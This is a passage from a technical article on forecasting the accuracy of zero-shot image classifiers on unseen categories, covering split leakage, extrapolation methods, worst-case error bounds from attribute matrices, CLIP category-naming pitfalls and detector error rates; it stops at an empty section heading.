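| Method | Animals, standard | Animals, revised | Birds, standard | Birds, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 57.1 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Romera-Paredes and Torr's method | 74.7 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
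| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

Only one of the 50 test birds, the indigo bunting, had leaked, and the bird results moved by a few points in either direction. On the animals, all 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 points. SAE, which also learns to match image features to attributes, fell from first place to ninth. The leak would therefore have misled someone choosing a method as well as someone forecasting accuracy.

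Some of the drop may have occurred because the revised split has different test animals, which could be harder to classify. But Xian and colleagues also found that, in the standard splits, every method did better on the leaked categories than on the others.

The problem is harder to fix with a VLM, because excluding monarchs from its training data means retraining it from scratch, and there is no short list of training categories to check. A rehearsal is still informative if the web images covered the unseen categories about as well as the labelled ones. If the unseen species lack labels because they are rare, they are probably rare on the web too, and a rehearsal on well-known species will overestimate accuracy. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) links a VLM's accuracy on a concept to how often the concept occurs in pretraining data, so the held-out categories should be about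 as common there as the unseen ones.

### How much the result depends on the split

In *Performance Variability in Zero-Shot Classification*, Molina and Sánchez (2021) drew 22 random splits of the categories in four image collections and trained two methods on each split. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over categories, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets.

| Collection | Romera-Paredes and Torr's method | SJE |
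|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN) | 55.9 (1.9) | 59.7 (2.2) |
| Birds (CUB) | 53.8 (2.2) | 56.2 (2.4) |
| Animals (AWA1) | 69.3 (9.0) | 69.5 (8.3) |
| Animals, other photographs (AWA2) | 71.5 (9.5) | 69.3 (9.6) |

On the last collection, a user who tried only one split could easily have measured 62% or 81% for a method that averages 71%.

This is partly because the usual animal split has only ten test categories, compared with 50 for birds and 72 for scenes. If Molina and Sánchez kept to those sizes, and single categories varied as much for animals as for birds, the spread for animals would be a little over twice that for birds, but it was about four times that for birds. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) suggests that the extra spread arises because different splits create very different tasks when categories differ a lot from one another. Testing on whales after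 training only on land animals is harder than testing on one more kind of deer, while bird species are fairly similar whichever ones a split hides.

Running more splits does not make up for having few categories. With 50 animals and ten in each test, 22 splits test each animal about four times. The 22 averages therefore draw on many of the same animals, so dividing their standard deviation by the square root of 22 would make the result look far more certain than it is.

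Comparing two classifiers is easier than forecasting either one's accuracy, because both can be tested on the same splits. SJE beat the other method by 2.4 points on the birds, only about one standard deviation, but the lead was consistent enough across splits to give a p-value of 0.0000024. Overlap between the splits makes such p-values smaller than they should be, though the advantage is probably real. On the animals, neither method was reliably ahead.

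Hiding more categories at once gives a broader test but leaves fewer for training. Molina and Sánchez also trained groups of 90 models, each on a random share of the training categories, and combined their scores. With 90% of the categories per model, accuracy was within 0.2 points of a single model trained on all of them. With 30%, it was between 1 and 6 points lower. Hiding a tenth of the categories at a time therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though combining 90 models may conceal some of the loss a single model would show. Hiding most of the categories is likely to make the forecast accuracy too low.

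Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, mostly on single categories. *Generative Zero-Shot Learning for Semantic Segmentation of 3D Point Clouds* (2021) reports 20 training runs of a method tested on ten unseen object categories. Average accuracy varied by only about two points between runs, but accuracy on some single categories varied much more. One explanation it gives is that some unseen categories had no similar seen category. A forecast for a single category should therefore average over several training runs if the final classifier will too.

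### Why one category is harder to forecast than the average

Let *s* be the standard deviation of accuracy between categories and *n* the number of held-out categories. If the categories are independent draws from one source, the standard error of their mean and the standard deviation of the forecast error for one new category are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \mathrm{SD}_{\text{new}}=s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

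The second formula gives a larger value because accuracy on a new category also varies around the mean. With *s* = 0.20 and ten held-out categories, the standard error of the mean is about 0.06, but the 95% range for one new category is about ±0.41 (1.96 × 0.21). If accuracy on the held-out animals averaged 70%, accuracy on okapis could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

That range is still a little too narrow, because *s* is also estimated from only ten categories. Using Student's t distribution to allow for this widens the range to plus or minus 0.47. Holding out a hundred categories instead of ten would cut the standard error of the mean to 0.02, but the range for a single new category would still be plus or minus 0.39.

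An average over several new categories is easier to forecast because their individual deviations partly cancel. For the mean of ten new categories, the standard deviation of the error is 0.20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.09, which gives a range of plus or minus 0.18. The rehearsal is therefore somewhat useful for judging whether the classifier will be worth using on ten new animals overall, but it is of little use for predicting how well it will do on okapis alone.

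To narrow the range for okapis, the project needs a signal that predicts which categories the classifier will label more accurately. If a signal had a linear correlation of 0.6 with accuracy across categories, the unexplained standard deviation would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, and the range from plus or minus 0.41 to about 0.33. The narrower range is still wide, and it doesn't include the error from fitting the signal to only ten categories.

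The measured spread can be misleading when categories have few examples. If every category has a true accuracy of 70% and five test images, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.20 between the measured accuracies. With 50 images per category, it produces 0.06.

### Correcting for the number of categories

A rehearsal usually has fewer candidate categories than the real task. A team may hold out ten kinds of animal for the rehearsal but need to sort photographs into a hundred kinds later. Each extra category is another chance for a wrong one to get the highest score.

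To correct for this, start with one input. Let *C* be the probability that its true category outscores a wrong category drawn at random. With *k* names on the list, the classifier is right if the true category outscores all *k* − 1 wrong ones. If these are independent random draws, and a category's score does not depend on what else is on the list, this happens with probability $C^{k-1}$. The expected accuracy is the average over inputs:

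$$A_k=\mathbb{E}\left[C^{\,k-1}\right]$$

Suppose the inputs fall into three groups, with invented figures:

| Share of inputs | *C* | Correct with 10 names | Correct with 100 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 0.98 | 83.4% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| All inputs | 0.9535 on average | 77.2% | 49.3% |

The expected accuracy is the average of *C* raised to the power *k* − 1 for each input, which here is 77% with ten names and 49% with a hundred. Averaging *C* before raising it to that power gives 65% and 0.9%. These figures are too low because half of the inputs are so easy that they mostly stay correct on a long list, and averaging first replaces their high *C* with a moderate one. For any list of more than two names, averaging first underestimates accuracy unless all inputs have the same *C*.

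Forecasting accuracy for a shorter list than the one in the rehearsal needs no estimate of *C*. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* gives the formula. If an input's true category outscored *m* of the $k_1-1$ wrong categories in the rehearsal, the share of random lists of *k* names on which the input would be correct is

$$\binom{m}{k-1}\Big/\binom{k_1-1}{k-1}$$

If a giraffe photograph scored higher for "giraffe" than for 37 of 39 other animals, the classifier would label it correctly on 59% of random lists of ten that include "giraffe". Averaging this percentage over all inputs gives the expected accuracy without running the classifier again.

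Accuracy on longer lists is harder to forecast because counting wins does not estimate *C* well enough. In a rehearsal with ten names, an input whose true category beats all nine others has an observed win rate of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power. In the example above, 77% of inputs would have this win rate, so counting would forecast 77% accuracy with a hundred names instead of 49%.

### Three ways to extrapolate

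Kay, Naselaris and colleagues met this problem in 2008 when they used brain scans to identify which photograph a person was looking at. They wanted to know how well this would work with a larger set of photographs. For each input, their method smooths the scores of the wrong categories into a continuous curve. The estimate of *C* is the share of the curve below the true category's score. They raise this estimate to the power *k* − 1 and average over inputs. If an input's true category outscored every rival in the rehearsal, the input now gets a value a little below 1, but how far below depends on the amount of smoothing.

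Small errors in *C* also don't cancel when *C* is raised to a high power. Suppose the true value is 0.98 for two inputs, and the estimates are 0.97 and 0.99. The average estimate is correct, but with a hundred names the two estimates give 4.9% and 37.0%, which average 21%, while the true value gives 13.5%.

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, by Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, avoids estimating *C* for each input. It uses *D*(*u*), the share of inputs whose *C* is at most *u*, and rewrites the expected accuracy as

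$$A_k=1-(k-1)\int_0^1 D(u)\,u^{k-2}\,du$$

*D* is the same for every list length. The method builds it as a weighted sum of fixed curves, using regression to choose the weights so that the formula reproduces the accuracies measured on lists of 2 to $k_1$ names. Putting a larger *k* into the formula then gives the forecast. To choose the width of the fixed curves, the method rehearses the extrapolation from half of the available categories to all of them.

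Zheng and colleagues tried both approaches on characters of the Telugu script, with three classifiers. The table compares their forecasts for 400 characters with the measured accuracy, in percent. "Smoothing" is Kay and colleagues' method, using the better of two automatic ways to set the amount of smoothing.

| Classifier | Measured | Regression, from 20 | Smoothing, from 20 | Regression, from 100 | Smoothing, from 100 |
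|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 98.6 | 96.1 | 49.0 | 98.4 | 89.1 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Support vector machine | 54.5 | 67.3 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 43.7 |

Each method was badly wrong for at least one classifier when starting from 20 characters. Starting from 100 worked better, though smoothing was still off by about ten points twice. These results come from a single random choice of characters. None of the three classifiers strictly meets the condition that each category's score is independent of the others.

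Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, proved that both earlier methods estimate the mean of $C^{k-1}$. Smoothing uses the scores but ignores the accuracies measured on shorter lists, while regression does the opposite. Their method, CleaneX, uses both scores and accuracies. A small neural network estimates *C* for each input from the scores of the true category and all the wrong ones. Training adjusts the network until the mean of $C^{k-1}$ matches the measured accuracy for each list length up to $k_1$. The forecast for a longer list uses the same formula, so it has to decline with *k* in a plausible way, which the regression forecasts did not always do.

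They compared the three methods on three tasks, repeating each 50 times with a different random choice of starting categories:

- **CIFAR-100**, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The classifier compared each image with the average feature vector of each category's training images, and the methods extrapolated from 10 categories to 100.
- **Faces** of 1,672 people with two photographs each. One photograph stood for the person and the other was the input. The methods extrapolated from 200 people to all 1,672.
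- **Brain scans** from Kay and colleagues' experiment. A model fitted on 750 photographs predicted the brain response to each of 1,000 others, and the classifier chose the photograph whose predicted response best matched the scan. The methods extrapolated from 200 photographs to 1,000.

The error was the root mean square difference between forecast and measured accuracy over all list lengths. CleaneX's error was lower than regression's by 18% on CIFAR-100, 32% on faces and 22% on brain scans. It beat smoothing by 7% on CIFAR-100 and 73% on brain scans, but smoothing was better by 38% on faces. CleaneX is therefore the safest choice of the three, though not always the most accurate.

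The brain-scan task is the closest to zero-shot classification because the classifier had no scans for the photographs it had to identify and worked from their content alone. The other two tasks used at least one labelled image per category. In all three, though, the starting categories were a random sample of the final list. Slavutsky and Benjamini still call the choice of starting categories a considerable source of error. If the first ten categories happen to be easy, no method can predict from their scores that the next ninety will be harder.

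### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that adding names to the list does not change a category's score. This holds for direct attribute prediction, methods with a fixed matrix, and CLIP-type models, where new names change the softmax probabilities but not the cosines. It does not hold for a general model that takes all the names in one prompt. For such a model, the rehearsal needs a list of realistic length, which may require adding names of categories without labelled images.

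The other assumption, that the categories are a random sample, is harder to meet. In Xian and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the best method scored 10.8% on the 1,000 categories with the most images and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest. The smaller set was harder because categories with few images tend to be more specialised. They concluded that the type of category matters more than how many there are.

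A list can also grow by becoming more detailed. If a project replaces "butterfly" with fifty species, most of the new categories are easily confused with one another, and *C* for a butterfly photograph will be lower than any rehearsal with "horse" and "tiger" suggested. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* proposes modelling such lists as a hierarchy of ever finer divisions, but leaves this to future work.

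In their later work on shifts between training and test categories, Slavutsky and Benjamini measured how much a change in the mix of categories can affect performance. They trained a model to judge whether two photographs show the same butterfly species. Of the training species, 10% were from the family Nymphalidae and the rest from Lycaenidae. The AUC is the probability that the model places two photographs of the same species closer together than two of different species. It was 0.869 for the training mix and 0.786 when 90% of the test species were Nymphalidae. In a similar test on faces, where 5% of the people in training and 95% in the test had blond hair, the AUC fell from 0.826 to 0.666.

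Random splits would almost never reveal this. Suppose a user has 100 labelled butterfly species, ten of them Nymphalidae, and hides ten at random. The chance that most of the hidden species are Nymphalidae is about 3 in 100,000. A user who expects to meet mainly Nymphalidae should hide those ten together, so that the classifier has to tell them apart from one another. The resulting average will be uncertain because it rests on ten species, but they belong to the family the user mainly expects to meet.

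This only works if the user knows which property of the categories will change. For cases where that property is unknown, Slavutsky and Benjamini changed the training. They drew many small random groups of categories, some of which by chance contained mostly the rarer type, and penalised the model for doing much better on some groups than on others. The AUC on the changed mix of categories rose from 0.786 to 0.838 for butterflies, but only from 0.666 to 0.697 for faces.

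## Finding the categories that their descriptions do not separate

A rehearsal on held-out animals gives only a wide range for how well the classifier will do on okapis, because it uses no information specific to them. The class-attribute matrix has a row describing the okapi. If that row is almost the same as the zebra's, a classifier may be unable to tell the two apart even with perfect attribute detectors. The user can compare the rows before collecting any okapi photographs.

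### The worst arrangement that fits the matrix

Different arrangements, or ways of dividing each category's members among the combinations of attributes, can fit the same matrix, as in the earlier example where every entry was 0.5. Under any one arrangement, the best rule is to look at the combination an input shows and choose the category to which most such inputs belong. Mazzetto and colleagues take the arrangement under which even this best rule makes the most errors, and use its error rate as their bound:

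$$Q=\max_{p\in P(A)}\Bigl(1-\sum_{v}\max_{j}\,p(v,j)\Bigr)$$

*A* is the matrix, *P*(*A*) is the set of arrangements that fit it, and *p*(*v*, *j*) is the share of all inputs that belong to category *j* and show combination *v*.

A real classifier can do better than *Q*, because real okapis may be easier to recognise than in the worst arrangement. But the matrix alone is not enough to guarantee an error rate below *Q*. Mazzetto and colleagues also prove that some rule guarantees an error rate no higher than *Q*, although it may have to choose at random between categories for some combinations.

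For two equally common categories, the bound depends only on the attribute whose shares differ most:

$$Q=\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1-\max_i\,|A_{1,i}-A_{2,i}|\Bigr)$$

In the matrix for zebra, okapi and tapir, zebras and okapis differ by 0.15 on stripes, 0 on hooves and 0.65 on black-and-white, so *Q* is (1 − 0.65)/2 = 0.175. Calling every black-and-white animal a zebra and the rest okapis gives this error rate, because it gets 5% of zebras and 30% of okapis wrong, an average of 17.5%.

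Whether using the stripes helps depends on the arrangement. The table shows this for two arrangements that both fit the matrix, leaving hooves aside.

| Attributes visible | Zebra, worst | Okapi, worst | Zebra, favourable | Okapi, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and black-and-white | 90% | 30% | 95% | 10% |
| Black-and-white only | 5% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Striped only | 5% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
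| Neither | 0% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

In the worst arrangement, zebras are more common than okapis in both black-and-white rows and less common in the other two. Checking for stripes never changes the answer, so the error rate stays at 17.5%. In the favourable arrangement, a black-and-white animal without visible stripes is always an okapi. The classifier then misclassifies only the 10% of okapis that show both attributes, and the error rate is 5%.

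Mazzetto and colleagues prove that for two categories, one can always add attributes in the unhelpful way, provided none has a larger gap than the best existing attribute. In the example where every entry is 0.5, the largest gap is zero, so *Q* would stay at 50% even if one added a hundred more attributes that are equally common in both categories.

The bound can be far too high for categories that differ a little in many ways, as bird species often do. Suppose two species differ on ten attributes, each visible in 65% of one species and 35% of the other. The bound is 35%, however many such attributes there are. If the attributes occurred independently, counting how many point to each species would reduce the error to about 17%.

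### Computing the bound for a longer list

With more than two categories there is no such short formula, but a linear program gives the answer. For *k* equally common categories it is

$$\begin{aligned}1-Q=\min\ &\sum_v \lambda_v\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{v:\,v_i=1}q_{v,j}=\frac{A_{j,i}}{k},\qquad \sum_v q_{v,j}=\frac{1}{k},\qquad \lambda_v\ge q_{v,j}\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

The unknowns $q_{v,j}$ describe an arrangement, which the first condition makes fit the matrix and the second makes equally balanced across categories. Minimising pushes each $\lambda_v$ down to the largest $q_{v,j}$ for that combination, which is the share of inputs that have the combination and that the best rule gets right. The minimum is therefore the accuracy of the best rule under the worst arrangement.

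For all three animals, *Q* is 21.7%. A simple rule guarantees an average error no higher than this: call an animal without visible stripes a tapir, a striped black-and-white one a zebra, and any other striped one an okapi. Under the worst arrangement, this rule misclassifies 10% of zebras, 5% of tapirs and 50% of okapis.

With *n* attributes there are $2^n$ combinations, so the program grows quickly. It has 32 unknowns for three animals and three attributes, and about 360,000 for ten animals and 15 attributes. The 85 attributes in Lampert and colleagues' table would give about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations. Mazzetto and colleagues therefore stop at 15 attributes. They start with none and repeatedly add the attribute that lowers the bound most.

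They also give a quick approximation that handles any number of attributes. It puts each category in at most one pair, chooses the pairs whose two-category bounds have the highest total, and multiplies that total by 2/*k*. The result never exceeds the true *Q* but can be well below it. For the three animals, it pairs zebra with okapi, leaves out the tapir, and gives 11.7% instead of 21.7%.

If the categories are not equally common, the user can replace 1/*k* with each category's actual share. For example, if nine photographs in ten showed zebras and the rest okapis, the black-and-white rule would be wrong on 7.5% of them instead of 17.5%.

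If the user does not know an entry, they drop its condition, and the worst arrangement can then give that entry any value. For example, if nobody knows how many okapi photographs look black-and-white, the bound for zebra and okapi rises from 17.5% to 42.5%, because only the 0.15 difference in stripes remains. Comparing the bound with and without an entry shows which missing entries are worth an expert's time.

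### Reading off the likely confusions

To find likely confusions, the user applies the two-category formula to every pair:

| | Zebra | Okapi | Tapir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | – | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| Okapi | 0.175 | – | 0.125 |
| Tapir | 0.05 | 0.125 | – |

The classifier is most likely to confuse zebra with okapi, followed by okapi with tapir. Okapi is in both pairs, so it is probably the category with the lowest accuracy. The calculation takes little compute even for long lists, since 200 bird species make only 19,900 pairs.

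When the value is high, adding an attribute that distinguishes the two categories can lower it. For example, adding "reddish-brown body", which is visible in 90% of okapi photographs and 2% of zebra photographs, lowers the bound for that pair to 6%. The classifier needs a detector that recognises the new attribute to achieve the lower error.

### How well the bound has matched real errors

Mazzetto and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of six attribute-based methods on four image collections. Three contain animals, birds and scenes like those in the rehearsals above. The fourth, aPascal-aYahoo, has 64 attributes and 32 categories of animals and vehicles, 12 of which serve as the unseen categories.

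Real errors were often well above the bound, but for birds and scenes they roughly followed it as the number of attributes grew. Mazzetto and colleagues judge this from plotted curves. This similarity is weak evidence, because they add attributes in an order that lowers the bound, and more attributes usually help a classifier anyway.

On the artificial data described earlier, the methods received the true attributes instead of images. They came close to the bound, which confirms that the worst arrangement is as hard as the theory predicts, but does not show how often photographs come near that arrangement.

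The pairwise values are more useful for a forecast, because they indicate which categories a classifier will mix up. On aPascal-aYahoo, Mazzetto and colleagues compared the pairwise bounds with the confusions of two methods, direct attribute prediction and the method of Romera-Paredes and Torr. The bounds were high within groups such as animals and vehicles, and both methods made many errors within the same groups. This comparison was also made by eye, using shaded squares. Even without the bounds, one would expect a classifier to confuse animals with other animals more often than with buses.

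They do not report a correlation between bounds and confusions, but they do report what they call skewness, which is the average bound over the errors a method made divided by the average bound over all pairs. Errors spread evenly over the pairs would give a ratio of 1. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors on the three animals: seven between zebra and okapi, two between okapi and tapir, and one between zebra and tapir. The average bound is 0.153 over these errors and 0.117 over the three pairs, so the ratio is 1.31.

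Across six methods and four collections, 23 of the 24 ratios were between 2.96 and 5.09. The exception was 1.20, for SAE on aPascal-aYahoo, where its accuracy was 16.5%. Real errors therefore fell mostly on pairs with high bounds. This is better evidence than the shaded squares, but the highest possible ratio depends on the matrix (for the three animals it is 1.5), so the ratios cannot be compared across collections. Mazzetto and colleagues also did not test whether a simpler measure, such as the distance between two attribute lists, would have worked as well.

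They chose a ratio over a correlation because how often a method confuses two categories depends on the other categories too. If a method labels every zebra, okapi and horse as a zebra, it never confuses okapi with horse, however similar their rows are. A forecaster should expect this and treat a group of similar categories as one risk, without trying to predict which label the classifier will give them all.

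For every collection except the animals, the matrices came from averaging the attribute annotations of each category's images, including images of the unseen categories. Someone without such images has to rely on estimates from an expert or a language model, and the bound will probably work less well with those.

### Names in place of attributes

A user of a CLIP-type model often has only the category names. Similar prototypes are then the nearest equivalent of similar rows. To find them, the user encodes the prompts for every category, computes the cosine between each pair of prototypes and lists the pairs with the highest values. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports that categories from the same vocabulary (a set of related names) have more similar scores, with smaller margins between the right name and the best wrong one, which makes them easier to confuse.

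No single cosine threshold works in general, because two close prototypes can still separate their images well if they differ in a direction along which the images also differ. Only identical prototypes make it impossible to choose. The user therefore has to calibrate the list on seen categories by checking how close two prototypes were when the model confused them.

A classifier can also fail on categories whose prototypes are well separated, and comparing the prototypes with each other would not reveal this. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a category's name as a noisy, misaligned observation of where its images lie. For example, the prototypes for "monarch" and "viceroy" could be far apart but also far from the butterfly images if the model links the words to royalty.

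Some problems are visible in the list of category names. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and has two called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). If the prompt is only the name, a CLIP-type model has the same prototype for both.

Other names differ but their meanings overlap. Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 ImageNet categories into 48 problematic groups, using four kinds of relation:

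- One category is a special case of another, as an African elephant is also a "tusker".
- One is part of another, as a space bar is part of a keyboard.
- The names are near synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".
- The objects usually appear together, such as a microphone and a stage.

OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, correctly classified 73.5% of validation images in these categories and 86.6% in the rest. The gap is partly due to Kisel and colleagues starting their search for the groups from categories on which another model made many errors. But a user can look for the same four relations in a list of category names without labelled data.

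Better wording cannot do much to separate true synonyms. OpenCLIP labelled 36% of the laptop pictures as laptops and 45% as notebooks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also found a handful of ImageNet pairs that cannot be distinguished by meaning or appearance, including one involving sunglasses. If the user does not need the distinction, merging the two categories removes the error.

### Names that mean something else

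A name can be unique on the list and still have a more common meaning than the intended one. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023) gives the example of "bow", which can mean a weapon or a ribbon, and notes that highly technical names also tend to work poorly. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) traces some of CLIP's errors to the names "bass" and "Bombay", and recommends "bass fish" and "Bombay Cat" instead.

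For some categories, renaming has a very large effect on accuracy. The table shows OpenCLIP's accuracy on five ImageNet categories before and after renaming, as reported by Kisel and colleagues.

| Earlier name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
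| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |

"Sorrel" usually means a plant, but in ImageNet it means a reddish-brown horse. The first three new names come from a list that OpenAI wrote for CLIP, and each adds the kind of animal. A user could have predicted these failures by asking a person or a language model what each name most often means, without showing the other category names.

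Nobody could have predicted the canoe result this way, because all the validation images in that category show kayaks, even though "canoe" is the category's correct name. A bad name can reduce accuracy on neighbouring categories too. Changing "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" also raised accuracy on "espresso machine" from 50% to 72%, although that name stayed the same.

These are among the largest gains in a list of 1,000 categories, and Kisel and colleagues found the names for coffeepot and kayak by trial and error on labelled images. The average effect is much smaller. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP type, with the bare name as the prompt. Accuracy on ImageNet was 81.1% with the WordNet names and 83.5% with OpenAI's. Revising the names further did not help (83.4%). Newer models still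 depend on the choice of names, but poor names will probably make a few categories fail badly rather than cause a small loss on all of them.

It is hard to measure how much of a model's error is due to names. Parisot and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and used 16 labelled images per category to learn a new word vector in place of each name. Accuracy on those categories rose from 69.4% to 82.7% across eleven datasets. But a method that kept the names and learned the words around them reached 82.6%, so most of the gain may come from adapting to the dataset rather than from correcting bad names.

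### Descriptions that differ on paper

Users can try to separate two similar names by adding descriptions, but these may not help if the writer describes one category at a time. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) gives the example of sparrows and wrens. "Brown" helps distinguish a sparrow from a goldfinch but not from a wren, which is also brown. The shape of the bill would separate sparrows from wrens.

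Their method first finds the categories closest to an image, for example the top ten. For each pair, a language model writes captions about visible differences, and CLIP then classifies the image again using those captions. Compared with descriptions that did not focus on differences, this raised the accuracy of a small CLIP model by 0.03 to 2.55 points on nine datasets, about one point on average. A user could apply the same idea before any images arrive, using the pairs of categories with the closest prototypes. If the captions describe no visible difference, or one that the expected photographs will not show, the pair belongs on the list of likely confusions.

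The small gains suggest that CLIP makes little use of such details. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with language-model descriptions of ImageNet categories. A small CLIP model scored 55.3% with names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with descriptions alone. The paper also cites earlier work in which random words worked as well as the descriptions, as long as the category name was included. Two descriptions that differ clearly to a human reader may therefore do little to help CLIP separate the categories.

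Adding detail to prompts can even lower accuracy. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) tested several models on sorting 285 photographs of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. With more descriptive prompts, MetaCLIP 2's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 55.1%. SigLIP, a weaker model, improved on the ambiguous categories when the prompts mentioned body cues. The set is small, but the result is reason enough to test any new wording on seen categories before relying on it.

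General models that follow instructions seem to use descriptions more than CLIP does. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL did better with descriptions rich in attributes than with existing, less detailed ones, though the difference shrank when the prompt also contained the category names. Comparing descriptions therefore probably predicts such a model's confusions better than it predicts CLIP's, particularly for categories whose names the model doesn't know.

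### Wrong metadata and failing detectors

All these checks assume that the metadata is correct. The bound for a pair of categories depends only on the largest gap between their entries in the matrix, so an error of 0.2 in that gap moves the bound by 0.1 if the same attribute still has the largest gap. The two entries that produce each pair's largest gap are therefore the most important to verify.

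The descriptions also have to be right for the pictures the user will take. If the wildlife project switches to infrared cameras, every animal looks black and white, so the 0.65 gap between zebra and okapi disappears and the bound rises to 42.5%. Language models make the same kind of mistake when given only a category's name. In Gare and colleagues' example, a language model describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless line drawings.

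Even a correct description of a category may not match the images labelled with it. Kisel and colleagues report that when an expert checked the 50 ImageNet validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", only one showed that species and 80% showed domestic ferrets. An accurate list of the black-footed ferret's attributes would have described almost none of these images.

Wrong labels can also make a poor prompt look good. On the "polecat" category, SigLIP 2 scored 84% with the prompt "a origami polecat" and at most 52% with any other single template Volkov and colleagues tried. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, and only 32% of the images in that category are correctly labelled.

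A high bound is therefore more informative than a low one. It means that the metadata leave two categories hard to separate even with a perfect detector. The 5% bound for zebra and tapir is reassuring only if the stripe detector works on both animals, and the matrix contains no information about that.

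## Carrying attribute detectors' error rates over to unseen categories

The wildlife project has no labelled okapi photographs, so it cannot test its stripe detector on okapis. It can instead measure how often the detector is wrong on zebras, tigers and the other labelled animals, and assume the same error rate for okapis.

Two rates describe a yes-or-no detector. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of images with the attribute that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the attribute that it flags. If 200 test images look black-and-white and the detector flags 160 of them, its TPR is 0.8. If it also flags 60 of 300 other images, its FPR is 0.2. The project has to measure both rates on images it did not use for training. It also has to use the final classifier's cut-off, because a stricter cut-off lowers both rates.

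The attribute labels need to describe individual photographs. In their experiments on animal photographs, Mazzetto and colleagues had attribute labels only for each kind of animal. Such labels mark a zebra photograph as showing hooves even when long grass hides them, which lowers the measured TPR of a detector that correctly detects no hooves.

### How detector errors shrink the gaps

Suppose that a detector's error rates depend only on whether the attribute is visible and not on which animal shows it. If $A_{c,m}$ is the share of category *c*'s images that show attribute *m*, the detector answers yes for a share

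$$B_{c,m}=\mathrm{FPR}_m+(\mathrm{TPR}_m-\mathrm{FPR}_m)\,A_{c,m}$$

Subtracting this share for one category from the share for another cancels the lone FPR term, so the gap between the two categories shrinks to TPR − FPR times its original size. The table applies this to the running example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for stripes, and 0.8 and 0.2 for black-and-white.

| Category | Striped | Detector answers "striped" | Black-and-white | Detector answers "black-and-white" |
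|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Okapi | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Tapir | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two-category formula of Mazzetto and colleagues still works with imperfect detectors if the detectors' outputs replace the attributes. The black-and-white gap between zebra and okapi then falls from 0.65 to 0.39, so the worst-case error rises from 0.175 to 0.305. For zebra and tapir, the worst-case error rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

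Detector errors can also change which attributes are worth adding. "Reddish-brown body" had a gap of 0.88 between okapi and zebra and lowered their bound to 6%. If its detector has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.35. That is smaller than the black-and-white detector's 0.39, so adding the attribute would not lower the bound.

All this assumes that the rates stay the same on the new animals. If the black-and-white detector's rates worsen to 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.195 and the error is about 0.40. A change on just one animal can raise the error as much. Suppose the detector works as before on zebras, but white leg stripes on a dark coat raise its FPR on okapis to 0.5. It then gives a positive result for 59% of okapis and 77% of zebras, and the error is 0.41. Rates measured on the labelled animals would not reveal either problem.

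The same shares can also give each category a forecast accuracy instead of a worst case. The earlier rule for the three animals classifies an animal as an okapi when the stripe detector outputs yes and the black-and-white detector outputs no. If the detectors' outputs are independent within each category, the forecast accuracy for okapis is 0.74 × 0.62 = 46%.

| Category | Perfect detectors | Rates from labelled animals | Black-and-white rates slip to 0.6 and 0.3 |
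|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| Okapi | 56% | 46% | 45% |
| Tapir | 95% | 86% | 86% |

Zebras lose the most accuracy because the rule recognises them only when both detectors give a positive result. The independence assumption is doubtful if both detectors respond to contrast, so these figures are less exact than they look.

### Sending part of an elephant down each branch

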